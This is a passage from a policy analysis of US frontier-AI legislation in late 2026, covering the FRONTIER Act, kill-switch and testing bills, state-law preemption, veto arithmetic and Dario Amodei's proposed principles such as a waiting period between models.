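Trahan announced on December 1 that she is updating the bill. The new version would give evaluators embedded access to the largest companies and require developers to report near misses as well as critical incidents. The government could order specific repairs, or pause a model, when a developer "fails to adequately mitigate catastrophic risk". That wording does not require the risk to be imminent, so the government could act much earlier than under the July text.

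### Which principles have a bill

Several other bills address some of the same issues. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control, according to Roll Call. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The idea gained attention after the July attack, when Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on such a bill in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been working on a narrower plan, under which companies would test for catastrophic risks and report them.

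Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, go much further than Amodei. Basu reports that they want to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and imprison violators for up to 20 years.

| Amodei's principle | Closest legislative vehicle | What the vehicle lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and incident disclosure | FRONTIER Act: published frameworks that cover internal use, and incident reports to Commerce | A separate assessment at the start of each training run; prompt disclosure of incidents to the public |
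| Government testing and the power to block | FRONTIER Act for blocking; Hawley–Blumenthal for testing; Lieu–Moran for shutdowns | A single bill that joins mandatory government tests to the power to block |
| Embedded evaluators | FRONTIER Act, with embedded access in Trahan's update | Little, if the update keeps what she has announced |
| Waiting period | None | A fixed wait before a new model may improve later ones |
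| Pacing the frontier | None that slows the industry without stopping it; Sanders–Casar would impose a pause | A compute cap, or capability thresholds tied to safety |

The first three principles therefore have sponsors in both parties and text that Congress could amend, but the last two, which would do most to slow AI development, do not. Anthropic said in October that it was still working out whether the pacing ideas could become law. Hashim says the leaked draft has useful provisions on automated AI research, and Trahan says her update will respond to the threat of recursive self-improvement, so either text would be a natural place for Congress to add a waiting period.

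A FRONTIER emergency order could look like a waiting period to the company, since it can bar internal use of a model for 90 days. But the Secretary would first have to find that a catastrophe was imminent, while Amodei's wait would apply to every much more capable model without that finding. The difference matters because the Secretary serves Trump. Under the July text he would also appoint the Under Secretary who writes the rules and licenses the evaluators, and a Democratic Senate would have no vote on the appointment.

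A fixed waiting period would begin even if the administration did nothing. The bill already lets state attorneys general enforce its reporting and evaluation duties, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. If Congress added a waiting period to those duties, California could sue a company that ignored it even if the federal government took no action.

Amodei's fifth principle would give an agency broader power than any bipartisan bill would. Parekh calls the combination of government testing and capability thresholds "something close to a license to train", because the agency could stop a training run without showing imminent danger. He considers this the essay's most far-reaching idea and the one that received the least attention.

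The July bill's timetable is also a problem. It gives officials 180 days to write the main rules and developers a year to publish their frameworks. If Trump signed it on March 1, 2027, the rules would be due at the end of August and the first frameworks in March 2028. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI may have automated AI research by then. Congress could shorten these deadlines, or write the waiting period into the statute in enough detail that it needs no further rules.

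### The fight over state laws

A federal AI law can set either a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which voids stricter state rules. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and California wanted reports within five. California could enforce its five-day deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

In 2025 Republicans tried to block state AI laws without setting federal rules in their place. The House passed their budget bill with a 10-year ban on such laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. According to Trahan, the White House then tried to add the ban to a defence bill. When that also failed, it told the Justice Department to challenge states that had AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the department has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

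In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released the next attempt, a draft called the Great American AI Act, which offered federal duties in exchange for preemption. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Conservatives objected too. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

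The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft but is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting requirements on AI developers in connection with catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, regulate the companies that use AI and apply their general laws. The summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets, but the word "new" makes it unclear whether existing laws are covered. The summary also gives no end date for the preemption, whereas Roll Call reported in September that it would last three years.

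Trahan now praises the defeat of the 2025 ban for saving those same three laws. She can defend both positions because her bill would replace the state laws with federal duties, while the ban offered no replacement. Anthropic drew this distinction in June, when it told Congress not to block state laws without first passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

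Anthropic's October draft applied that position in a way that angered its allies. It would have displaced the three state laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only another act of Congress could have strengthened the rules. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of AVERI as saying that a law displacing state safety rules should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time". Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised changes within days. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said on December 7 that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it himself and that his staff had gone beyond their task.

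In the November essay, Amodei favors a floor in most areas. Parekh adds that he recalls publicly opposing the 2025 ban and means his principles to apply to state and foreign laws as well. This position clearly differs from the October draft, and congressional offices will need to know which of the two Anthropic's lobbyists are now asking for.

A federal floor would allow the differing state rules that Rep. Jay Obernolte wants to avoid. His office says the bill creates a uniform national standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations". A patchwork of waiting periods would be especially awkward. If federal law required 60 days and New York required 120, a company with researchers in both New York and California would have to wait 120 days everywhere or somehow keep the model out of its New York team's work. In practice, the strictest large state might set the waiting period for the whole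 country. Someone who thinks 60 days is far too short would welcome that, but it would also let one state's legislators make a decision about the national lead over China.

The floor also gives Amodei less to bargain with in Congress. Many Republicans and AI companies want one national rule, and preemption is the main thing Democrats can offer them in exchange for their support. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, which implies that a strong enough standard might win her over. A bill with no preemption would have to win Republican votes on safety alone.

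### Getting past a veto

On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With those numbers, if every member voted and every Democrat voted yes, a bill would need the following support.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 4 |
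| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 29 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |

An override would therefore need votes from a sixth of House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators, plus one more Republican for each seat by which Democrats fall short of Hashim's figures. Congress overrode Trump once in his first term, in January 2021. He had vetoed the annual defence bill partly because it did not repeal Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from many lawsuits. Republicans defied him over a bill that Congress had passed every year for decades, and voting for a new regulator would be much harder for them.

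Two professors who spoke to Stanton disagree about how likely Republicans are to work with Democrats on AI. Steven Cohen of Columbia expects Democrats to try to regulate AI and the administration to "veto anything enacted". He thinks a bipartisan approach is possible but unlikely, because enough Republicans would have to move away from Trump's movement to override his veto. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, says Trump's support for AI leaders had left Republicans no freedom to act. But she thinks they have now "seen the consequences of their inaction" and may work with Democrats on AI safety.

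Some evidence supports Parthasarathy's view. Republicans have sponsored the FRONTIER Act, the kill switch bill and the Energy Department tests, and nearly all of their senators voted to remove the ban on state laws in 2025. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally then running for the Senate in Michigan, said in September that Amodei's warning had convinced him "we must slow down development". But none of this required a vote against Trump on a safety bill he had vetoed, so it does not refute Cohen. Winning four Republican senators' votes looks attainable, but winning 11 would require something to change, such as a serious incident.

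Most hopes for a law therefore rest on a bill that Trump would sign. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londoño (2026) writes that members of the new Congress favor heavy-handed rules, but that any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch. He sees this as an opening for legislation that addresses the core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

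A compromise of that kind could include published safety frameworks, incident reports and perhaps outside audits. It would almost certainly exclude the waiting period and the thresholds, because both are meant to slow companies down. A light-touch law like this would help a lot if the "core concerns" are about companies hiding their risks, but it would mainly provide better records of the process if they are about AI soon improving itself faster than anyone can check.

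Hashim, by contrast, predicts that Congress will pass a bill stronger than FRONTIER within the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. He argues that Trump might sign it because Trump hates losing and may blame his advisers for guiding him badly, and because AI companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president in 2028. In September, Basu thought consensus on federal AI regulation was almost unimaginable, probably until early 2029, whichever party won Congress, though he said political pressure might produce narrow bipartisan measures.

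Londoño's argument depends on Trump losing nothing if no bill passes, which is becoming less true. Without a federal law, states will keep adding their own, and the companies Trump wants to help will have to obey them. That gives him a reason to accept more than he would like in exchange for preempting state laws. He has also signed the White House accord, and would find it hard to explain vetoing measures he had called "morally binding". A bill that made the accord compulsory and added Trahan's embedded evaluators looks more likely to pass than Hashim's version, but it would enact little of what is new in Amodei's essay.

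Democrats could also attach AI provisions to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto. The annual defence bill usually passes in December, so the new Congress would probably finish its first one late in 2027. Spending bills are due sooner, because the fiscal year ends on September 30, but a veto then could shut down much of the government, and voters might blame either side. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the rules exclude provisions with little effect on the budget, and Trump could veto that too. All these bills suit short provisions that both parties have already discussed, so a waiting period with no text, no hearings and a dozen undefined terms is a poor candidate.

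### What can happen without Trump's signature

States can pass AI laws without the president. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith et al. (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to remain after the midterms, even if the elections also lead to a federal standard. Illinois has passed the first law to require annual independent safety audits of frontier companies, and California will soon certify independent evaluators. New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act, according to Trahan.

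A state could also enact Amodei's waiting period. California is the obvious choice, since Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters there. The Justice Department would probably sue, and companies could move some research to other states, although few would move their best researchers over a 60-day wait. While Trump is president, a state law looks like a more promising way to enact the fourth principle than an act of Congress.

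Trump could also act alone, and he has not always opposed oversight. In June he signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as the reporter Allison Mollenkamp noted. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* interprets the order as a turn towards overseeing the most powerful models, at least for national security. He could make such reviews a condition of federal contracts. But the next president could cancel that order, as Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's order requiring companies to report their largest training runs.

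The new majority's committees can begin work in January by calling witnesses and demanding documents. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, has proposed a bipartisan Senate committee on AI with subpoena power. A committee with that power could demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report, including METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the company's acceleration. Members would then know far more than the public does about how urgently the country needs a speed limit before they had to vote on one.
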